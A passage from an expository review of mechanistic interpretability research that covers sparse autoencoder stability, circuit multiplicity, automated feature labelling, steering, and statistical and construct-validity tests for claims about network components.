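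Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, list five requirements for an ideal dictionary: one concept per feature, one feature per concept, no missing concepts, no unused features, and few features active at once. These requirements presuppose a correct number of concepts. A dictionary with too few features must omit or merge concepts, and one with too many must contain duplicates or features that never activate. In the example of coloured shapes, whether there are six concepts or nine depends on what someone wants to explain. Zhang and Wang add that a dictionary meeting all five requirements could still be unsuitable for causal work, which also depends on how later layers use the features.

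### Different directions in the same region

Two analysts who rotate a pair of factors differently still agree on the plane the factors span. If the differences between dictionaries are mostly of this kind, they matter less than they seem to.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder's dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity with the feature was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When the researchers repeated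 the experiment on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, so stability seems to reflect something the network has learned.

The main directions among the unstable features in one dictionary also accurately described the unstable features in others, so these features weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a toy example of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time they trained a new autoencoder. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because training could recover the plane but not the particular directions within it.

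Ablating whole groups of features may avoid part of the rotation problem. If R mixes only the features within a group, setting the group to zero gives the same activation in either description. Two researchers who disagree about which directions in a plane are the features can therefore agree on the effect of ablating the plane.

In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of their variance, so some agreement between dictionaries is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises as in the toy example. Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard ones on toy data, but Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2. There, a standard autoencoder had only 0.3%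 unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Circuits with different connections might also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a simple copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, the model must continue with D. The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were.

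The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found using only one group of tokens also helped with the others. A core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeating the search with the same kind of token also produced different circuits, so the search was probably choosing among equivalent ones. The tests did detect real differences in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to use different components for two rules. However, the tests did not look for differences between features inside a component.

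*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found no such equivalence for the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, such as how to ablate a connection and how to score a circuit, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections in either circuit were in both. Differences in size explain some of this, since a circuit with 10 connections can't share more than 0.1% with a circuit of 10,000. But the circuits' behavior also agreed barely more than expected by chance (0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement).

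Mahale then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common attributed it mainly to late layers. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, two statements differed 27% of the time. Statements from random circuits differed 38% of the time, so the search produced more agreement than chance, but not enough for two analysts to reliably reach the same conclusion.

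The studies used different models and tasks, but their designs probably also explain part of the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and varied its inputs, whereas Mahale also varied what counts as a good circuit. The search may return several versions of one answer when the standard is fixed, but changing the standard may change the question. In either case, researchers need to test separately whether the circuits are equivalent, such as by running each one on the inputs used to find the others.

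### Levels of description and practical use

Whether two explanations count as different also depends on how detailed they are. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list before checking it, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm and compared internal activations across algorithms, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means the two algorithms' activations are indistinguishable. The average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

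If a network sorts its list in descending order, it is correct to say either that it sorts the list or that it sorts the list in descending order. These explanations have different levels of detail and are compatible. Sun and Toneva argue that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level, and that trying to define equivalence without one leads to absurd results.

This answers only part of the worry about multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level of detail fixed, so two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons do conflict. Saying that a behaviour comes mainly from early layers also conflicts with saying that it comes mainly from late ones.

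For many purposes, a decomposition may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and describe features that help with one task but hinder another. Features that represent the language of a text help a researcher make a model reply in a chosen language, but a search system can match texts across languages better without them. They also note that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of its role in the network is wrong.

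The pragmatic view works less well when people need to know what will happen outside the tests. Suppose a developer measures only the output h₁ + h₂. Raising h₁, h₂ or s by 1 has the same effect on that output, so the developer can use any of them. But if another part of the system depends on h₁ − h₂, raising h₁ increases it by 1, raising h₂ decreases it by 1, and raising s leaves it unchanged. A developer who has to guarantee that nothing else changes can't treat the three as interchangeable.

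## From a component that is used to a concept with a name

Two researchers can agree that a network uses a certain direction and still disagree about what to call it. Labeling it "politeness", for example, makes a further claim about which texts will activate the feature, and people usually take the label to imply what will happen if they change the feature too. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Thurstone faced it when he found a factor that could have been either radicalism or religion.

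### How researchers label features

A large dictionary has too many entries for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the network on a large collection of texts and record each feature's values. For each feature, they pick the texts that activated it most, and sometimes a few that activated it less. A second language model reads these texts and writes a short description of what they have in common.

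Every step of this procedure concerns inputs, so none tests whether or how later layers use the feature. The label also depends on the collection of texts. If none of them activates a feature, researchers call it dead and can't label it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features from autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts using the words that each feature seemed to promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from the MLP layers. In about three-quarters of the successful cases, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough.

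### What triggers a feature and what it does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose describing features by their outputs as well. One of their methods multiplies a feature's direction by the weights the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, which gives a list of the tokens the direction directly favours. Another amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a description.

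They then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, each of two random features, and collected the text the network produced each time. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

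Across about 12,000 features from four models, descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23 the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13, the descriptions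 had no clear relation. Careless labelling can't explain these differences, since all the descriptions had passed the tests, so a feature can have one accurate description for its inputs and another for its effects.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often features that respond to certain tokens also make the model more likely to produce them. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. The output score is how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list becomes when the feature is strongly amplified after the words "In my experience,". They scored 100 features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while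 features in the last third showed the opposite. Features in between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

Two features show the difference. A layer 8 feature that favours the token "primary" is also active on it, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005, and a strong push made the model write "school" over and over. A layer 22 feature that favours "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and a suitable push produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

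Arad and colleagues count the first feature as a failure for steering, and it is one if the goal is text about primary things. The result makes sense if the later layers respond to the feature as a sign that the last word was "primary", since "school" is a likely next word. The label "the word 'primary'" then correctly describes the information the feature carries, even though it is a poor guide to what the model will write.

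Arad and colleagues also report that leaving out features with low output scores improves steering by a factor of two to three on AxBench, the benchmark that had found steering with autoencoder features much worse than prompting. Much of that improvement appeared before they left out any features. AxBench had reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for features at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, while their own run with all the features scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model that judges the replies is inconsistent. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, so selection improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at the first layer and 1.2 at the second. The smaller figure agrees better with Jørgensen and Hansen, who found that screening features by their effect on the output made only a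 modest difference.

### Good label scores from random networks

Researchers often judge a feature's label by how well it predicts the feature's activations, then average the scores over a dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high average means that the dictionary describes something the network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language.

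They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model wrote a label for each feature. The same model then read each label alongside texts with certain words marked, and had to decide in which texts the marked words had activated the feature. The scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random copies did worse in the smallest.

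The test can detect a case where labels should fail. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained network with each word's usual representation replaced by fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. Labels for this version scored close to chance.

A random network probably does well because it still gives different words different activations. If "primary" always produces roughly the same pattern, an autoencoder can learn a direction for it, and the label "the word 'primary'" will predict that feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the label scores did not reflect this. Autoencoders may still find things that networks have learned, but Heap and colleagues conclude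 that a high average score doesn't establish that they do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to activate them. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a benchmark of targeted edits to the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72, so an intervention test did not distinguish them either.

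These autoencoders were only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, enough for a good deal of learning, and in every version training could still adjust the other half of the autoencoder. The results are therefore only weak evidence that learned directions are worthless, but much better evidence that neither score can show whether the directions are the right ones.

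### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Instead of reading labels, a researcher can score features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour. For example, a feature might be most active when the model is confident of the right answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such a score does not in general determine the effect of changing the feature.

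The activation (a, b) from the steering example, in which b is 0 on every prompt, can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose one network outputs a and another outputs a + 5b. Both have the same activations and outputs on every prompt, so any score calculated from these is also the same. But raising b by 1 doesn't change the first network's output, while it raises the second's by 5. The general result covers any edit that, on average, moves the activation in a direction in which activations do not vary across prompts. It assumes that nothing else is known about how the output depends on the activation.

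In practice, researchers who have the network know much more than that. They can compute its gradient g, the list of sensitivities that determines the effect of a small steering push, and they can average the predicted effect of an edit over the prompts.

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's prediction with that of a probe, a straight line fitted to the relation between a feature's activation and the model's output. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For a typical feature, the gradient predicted an effect only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's slope implied. When they pushed features slightly, the output changed almost exactly as the gradient predicted.

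For ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in only 17% to 35%. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicted no change whenever a feature was active only on earlier words, because it read only the last word of each prompt. It therefore scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it missed many effects, not because it usually predicted the opposite of what happened.

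The difference also affects which features a researcher would choose. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one that had the largest effect when steered. It was 16 times for the gradient, 3 times for a statistical test of feature importance and once for the probe's slope. For very strong steering, at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's predictions were usually wrong by more than half.

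The gradient's success on small pushes is expected, since it measures the effect of a very small intervention. The discovery scores' failure matters more for labels, because a label based on activating texts uses the same kind of evidence. A gradient gives only the size and sign of an effect on a chosen output, so someone still has to work out which concept, if any, the feature represents.

### One feature at many strengths

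Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who replaced Qwen's disclaimers with a philosopher's voice by steering, designed their study to test whether feature labels hold up across a range of strengths. They asked three models introspective questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and looked for features that were more active in the characteristic replies than in recipes and instructions. They labelled each feature from the replies on which it was most active. They steered with strengths from −1,000 to 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, −400 to 400 in Gemma 2 2B and −10 to 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. The ranges differ because typical activation vectors are much shorter in Gemma (about 772 units) and Llama (about 35 units) than in Qwen.

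Three of the Qwen features responded very differently:

| Label | Share of replies with | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer | A disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Humans creating art | Philosophical words | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |
| Metaphysical questions | Philosophical words | 3% | 18% | 49% | 51% | 1% |

Pushing the first feature up removed the disclaimers, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that its label names a context in which the feature is active, not its effect. The second feature behaved more regularly, but its label, which is about art, is no better as a guide to its effect. Half the prompts in that test asked for a recipe or instructions, so the 99% figure means that words such as "consciousness" and "meaning" appeared in nearly all of those replies too. The third feature's fall at +1,000 had nothing to do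 with its meaning, since 89% of the replies at that setting were repeated words or nonsense.

The disclaimer feature is less clear-cut than it looks, because few of the replies at +500 were fully coherent and because the label may have been a poor choice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the four replies that most activated the feature to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, without saying where they came from. Both runs described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers, though half of the replies began with one. The activating texts supported at least two labels, but only "introspective reflection" would have led a researcher to expect roughly the contemplative voice that appeared at +500.

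When the two runs read replies from the steered model instead, both described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The original replies couldn't have shown that, because they all answered introspective questions.

In Gemma, pushing down a feature with a similar label raised the share of replies written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, while the share with disclaimers fell only from 97% to 61%. A label about disclaimers predicts that they will fall but doesn't predict the "we", so it was incomplete rather than wrong. In Llama, a feature labelled as encyclopedic talk about AI's capabilities behaved more as its label suggests. Pushing it up by 10 put the vocabulary of Llama's introspective replies into 50% to 80% of recipes and instructions, and the text stayed varied.

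Nobody yet knows how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a fixed rule to the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found one candidate, which turned out to be repetitive text. They don't estimate how common such cases are, because Qwen's writing had already deteriorated at the strengths needed to change its style.

### Politeness or formality?

A label can also be wrong even when every intervention supports it. Suppose a researcher studying a model that drafts replies to messages finds a feature that is most active on sentences like "We would be most grateful for your assistance". The researcher labels it "politeness" and tests it on courteous business letters, where the feature's value is 4, and rude text messages, where its value is 0.

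Ablating the feature while the model answers a business letter makes the draft noticeably less polite. Adding 4 to the feature's value while the model answers a rude message makes the draft more polite, and so does patching in the feature's value from a letter. The model clearly uses the feature, and each result is what we would expect if its label were correct.

But suppose the feature really tracks formal register, the style of official letters and documents. Let p be 1 for a polite text and 0 for a rude one, and let f be 1 for a formal text and 0 for a casual one. The network computes the feature's value as

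z = 4f

Every polite text in the test is formal and every rude one is casual, so p = f and the value also always equals 4p.

More interventions on the feature, using the same texts, would not reveal the mistake. Ablation sets z to 0, patching sets it to 0 or 4, and steering adds a chosen amount. The effect depends on the new value and the rest of the activation, not on how the network computed the old value. Both names imply the same old value for each of these texts, so each intervention makes the same change to z under either name.

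The researcher could rate the drafts for formality as well as politeness. That might show that the feature has a broader effect than its label suggests, but if the model has learned to write formally and politely at the same time, both ratings will change together. To find out which property of the input sets the feature's value, the researcher needs texts that have one property without the other:

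| Text | Value if it tracks politeness | Value if it tracks formality |
|---|---|---|
| "We would be most grateful for your assistance" | 4 | 4 |
| "Shift your junk, idiot" | 0 | 0 |
| "Thanks a million, you're a star!" | 4 | 0 |
| "Remove your belongings forthwith" | 0 | 4 |

If the last two values are 0 and 4, "formality" is the better name. Running these texts is also an intervention, on the input rather than the feature. It makes ablation informative again. Setting the feature to zero while the model reads "Thanks a million, you're a star!" should change nothing if the feature tracks formality, but should change the output if the feature tracks politeness and the model uses it there.

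An automatic label test could easily miss the problem. In the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, a language model might write five polite sentences, three of them formal, and five neutral sentences, one of them formal. The feature's average activation would be 2.4 on the polite sentences and 0.8 on the neutral ones, so the label "politeness" would pass.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but lack the property in the label, such as the eviction order in the last row. They rank selected activating texts as weak evidence for a feature's description, correct predictions on new texts as moderate evidence, and success on hard negatives and against similar features as stronger evidence. Even then, the texts can rule out only the alternative descriptions that someone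 has thought of. A feature that responds to words people seldom use in conversation, such as "forthwith", could give the same four values as one that tracks formality.

### Components with no existing name

Sometimes no familiar word fits a concept, especially when the network learned without human examples, as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond existing chess knowledge. To test whether people could learn these concepts, they gave four top grandmasters positions that typified them, and the grandmasters improved at solving such positions.

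This kind of test doesn't depend on a name, because players can show that they have learned something by choosing better moves. The result is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from what a network has discovered, though four players are too few to show how widely it would hold. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters now have the same concept as AlphaZero. A related idea of their own might lead them to the same moves in those positions, just as "politeness" and "formality" give the same values for business letters and rude messages. Testing the players on positions where the two ideas lead to different moves would help to show which one they are using.

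Another approach is to invent a word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining words for the concepts that people and AI systems need to discuss. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a new word to a language model by training only the list of numbers that represents the word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In an informal experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained a word that made the model reply in one sentence when a prompt used it to describe the kind of answer wanted.

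They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word. One was "lack", which seemed to have little to do with short answers. But when they used "lack" in a prompt, it turned out to be what they call a machine-only synonym, a word that affects the model in a way people would not expect from its meaning. A model's own description of a concept can therefore help control the model and still mislead a person who reads it.

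In this experiment the researchers chose the behaviour first and trained a word to produce it, whereas someone who discovers a feature starts with the feature and has to find out what it means. A new word for the feature would avoid the associations of "politeness" but would need the same tests. People could treat an invented word as the name of something real as easily as a familiar one if they used it to explain the model's replies before they knew what the feature responded to.

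### Who chooses the variables

According to a more general argument, causal variables always reflect the interests of the people who choose them. Causal methods can estimate whether X affects Y once someone has defined both, but they can't supply the definitions. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about obesity. The question of whether it causes death has no definite answer, he argued, until someone specifies what would change a person's weight and how, just as the effect of lowering total cholesterol depended on which drug was used. Similarly, whether politeness affects a model's reply depends on whether "politeness" includes formality, flattery or tact.

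This argument also applies to sparse autoencoders, even though they find features automatically. Researchers choose the texts, the layer, the dictionary size and the preference for sparsity. They also decide whether the features look sensible, usually by comparing them with concepts that people already understand. There are far more possible sets of variables than anyone could examine, and researchers learn nothing about hypotheses they can't express in the variables they chose.

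The argument is right about where variables come from, but some choices are still better than others. If the four texts above give values of 4, 0, 0 and 4, "formality" predicts all of them and "politeness" only two, whatever the researcher hoped to find. The features that Guo and colleagues chose by gradient more often had the largest effects, and nobody's interests could have changed that result. Researchers can also make their choices easier to dispute by publishing the definition of a concept and the examples they used to check it. Someone who disagrees can then label the same examples or add harder ones.

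Which predictions matter still depends on what people use the feature for. A company that handles only courteous business letters and rude text messages could call the feature "politeness" without making a mistake. A tenants' advice service that used it to find hostile letters from landlords would miss the eviction notices, because they are hostile but formally worded.

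## Planning and reading many cheap tests

A script that ablates, patches and steers one feature can do the same to ten thousand others. This makes it much easier to find out which components a network uses, though it also makes it easier to find a few results that look impressive but mean nothing.

### What low cost makes possible

The biggest saving comes from running the same input with and without an edit. Suppose a model's preference for "great" over "terrible" has a standard deviation of 2 across film reviews, and steering a feature raises that preference by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A researcher who steered the model on half of the reviews and compared them with the other half would need about 6,400 reviews to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.05. Running each review with and without steering gives the same precision from 16 reviews.

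The researcher can also test an intervention at many strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did to distinguish counterweights from backups, and can remove several components together. But a thousand components allow 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so the researcher has to choose which combinations to try.

Gradients further reduce the computation needed to screen single components, because one backward pass through the network gives the output's sensitivity to every activation. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass can approximate all the patching effects that would otherwise take thousands of forward passes to measure.

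Guo and colleagues give an example of what such a screen can catch. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A score based on activations ranked one feature first for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature moved the activations four times as far as ablating the other, but barely changed the probability. Ablating the other raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. They acknowledge that they picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

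### Successes by chance and by selection

Suppose 100 of 10,000 features affect an output. A test that detects 80% of real effects and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other features will report 80 real effects and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its discoveries will be correct.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* tries to limit the share of false discoveries. For each feature, it creates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. It then predicts the label from the features and knockoffs together. A useless feature and its knockoff are equally likely to get the larger weight, so the number of knockoffs that win by a given margin estimates the number of useless features that do. From 512 active features in Pythia-70M, with sentiment labels and a target of 10% false discoveries, the method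 kept 129, which the rule allows only if at most 11 knockoffs win by the same margin.

The paper suggests that researchers could then report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but that limit is guaranteed only on average over many such analyses. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the features well. The paper draws them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are never negative and are often exactly zero. The method tests whether features are associated with sentiment, not what happens when a feature is changed.

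When a researcher intervenes on a network, the effect of an edit on one input is exact, so the uncertainty comes from which inputs were sampled. Almost every component has some effect. With enough inputs, a test for any effect at all would therefore detect one in nearly every component, and most of these findings would be true but unimportant. Requiring a minimum effect and comparing each component with similar ones is better than requiring a smaller p-value.

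*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) makes such a comparison for 600 features from two Pythia models. Each feature was chosen because it was unusually active just before a particular token. A feature passed if ablating it harmed the prediction of that token more than other predictions, by at least about two standard errors. Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, 45% (about 180) passed, and chance alone would account for about ten of those. Control features from the same layer, with similar activity but a different associated token, passed only 0.5% of the time.

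The other 55% may have failed because they lack the proposed role or because the test is not sensitive enough. To check the test's sensitivity, the study also ablated directions that the gradient identified as important for the token. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller model, but it often found the wrong relative effect in the larger one, so a failure in the larger model means little. Raising features where they are normally inactive supported 65% of them, so a feature can fail one reasonable test and pass another.

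A researcher who picks the largest of many estimated effects tends to overestimate it. If 1,000 components have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.32. Choosing the best layer, strength or measure inflates results in the same way. Repeating the chosen test on new inputs removes the inflation, as long as the researcher doesn't use the new results to choose again.

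### Checking results as they arrive

When tests are easy to run, researchers are also tempted to watch the results and stop when they look good. If a component has no effect and they check the results at ten evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 19% chance of wrongly finding an effect.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses anytime-valid tests, which allow researchers to check as often as they like. One version works like a series of bets. To test whether a score between 0 and 1 has an average of m, the researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each run on whether the score will be above or below m:

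new money = old money × (1 + λ(score − m))

Here λ is the size and direction of the bet, which the researcher chooses using only earlier results. If the average is m, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. So if it reaches 20, the researcher can reject m at the 5% level. The values of m not yet rejected form a confidence interval that remains valid whenever the researcher stops.

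Asiaee applied this to the name task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the model's original preference for the right name that patching in a circuit's activations restored. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the average score was at least 90%. A more cautious anytime-valid method, which does not adjust for how little the scores vary, needed 1,875 runs.

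A circuit of only three heads passed the same test in 110 runs, so passing doesn't show that either circuit is the model's whole mechanism. The result also depends on which interventions are used. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee kept half of the units in one layer and swapped some of their values between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The tests can make either figure precise, but someone still has to decide which kind of swap the claim is about.

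Anytime-valid tests don't by themselves correct for testing many components. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components. With 1,000 components and an overall limit of 5%, the money in each component's test must reach 20,000 times its starting amount instead of 20 times. If the money grows by a steady percentage per run, that takes about 3.3 times as many runs, which is a small increase when each run takes little compute.

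### Rules from psychology that still apply

No single observation defines a concept such as anxiety. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that such a concept is justified by its place in a nomological network, a web of lawful relations with other concepts and with observable things. For example, a measure of anxiety should rise before an exam, predict who avoids threatening situations, and be related to but distinct from depression.

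Some descriptions of language model components lead to several predictions that researchers can test separately. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head makes "B" more likely. This description predicts where the head will attend and what its weights will look like. It also predicts that an earlier head will supply information about the preceding token, and that the model will get better at continuing repeated sequences when such heads form during training. If the only evidence for a circuit is the set of prompts used to find it, naming the circuit adds little to a list of its parts.

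A prediction is useful only if it can fail, so a researcher should choose the measure, threshold and inputs before running the test. For example, they might decide to reject the claim that a feature carries a reviewer's verdict if patching the feature between new reviews changes the model's verdict less than 60% of the time. Without such a rule, they can explain away a failed prediction by calling a circuit "distributed" when its effects are weak or "general-purpose" when it affects everything.

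Testing a circuit on a related task that it shouldn't perform can also help show how specific it is. For a circuit that chooses between two names, subject–verb agreement is a better comparison than arithmetic, because agreement also requires keeping track of who did what. If the circuit restores 90% of the model's performance on names but only 30% on agreement, it is fairly specific. If it restores 90% on both, it may consist mostly of parts that every task needs.

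In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 features for politeness and for formality. One method measures how well a feature's activation separates texts with the trait from texts without it. The other steers the feature and has people rate the replies. The table shows some of the correlations the researcher might find, depending on the texts:

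| Scores compared | Polite and formal texts differ | Polite texts are all formal |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness by activation, politeness by steering | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Formality by activation, formality by steering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Politeness by activation, formality by activation | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Formality by activation, politeness by steering | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show that the second set of texts can't separate formality from politeness. With those texts, a feature's formality score predicts the politeness of the steered replies as well as its politeness score does. The first two rows alone would suggest that both sets of texts had confirmed both traits.

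Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when they share few assumptions. A circuit found by patching will usually pass a patching test, and two gradient methods can make the same mistake if the network is far from linear. Inspecting the weights for signs of copying doesn't require running the model, so it is a more independent check. But disagreement isn't always evidence against a feature. The feature that was active on "primary" and made the model write "school" had two accurate descriptions, one of its input and one of its output.

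### A proportionality test for a network

Researchers can also use VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, in which a treatment that acts only through a shared factor must change each measure in proportion to its loading on that factor. Suppose a researcher records the model's preference for "great", its score out of ten for the film, and the warmth of its one-sentence summary for every film review. Once put on the same scale, the three outputs correlate at 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 reproduces these correlations exactly, but this is not evidence for a single factor, because one factor can usually fit any three positive correlations.

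Steering gives the claim a chance to fail. Here are the average effects of raising two different directions:

| Output | Loading | Effect of direction A | Effect ÷ loading | Effect of direction B | Effect ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for "great" | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Score out of ten | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Warmth of summary | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

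Direction A's effects are what we would expect if it raised one shared cause by 0.5, but Direction B's are not, because the score should have risen by 0.30.

The test assumes linearity, meaning that each output changes by a fixed amount per unit of the shared cause. If the model already gives most films nine or ten, the score has little room to rise, and even a direction that controls the shared cause could produce B's pattern. The test also assumes modularity, meaning that the push affects the outputs only through the shared cause. A push that also disturbed the part of the model that writes numbers would violate this assumption.

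The researcher can check for a ceiling by repeating the test at a tenth of the strength. Effects of 0.040, 0.030 and 0.020 would suggest that the score had reached its ceiling at full strength, while effects of 0.040, 0.005 and 0.020 would suggest that B doesn't act only through the shared cause, even at low strength. With thousands of reviews, the ratios between the effects are more informative than the p-value.

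Direction A could still be a bundle of many small features, as in Thomson's model of intelligence. Unlike Thomson, the researcher can intervene on each feature separately. If some features affect only the score and others only the summary, the direction combines several causes.

### A neutrino model with two outputs

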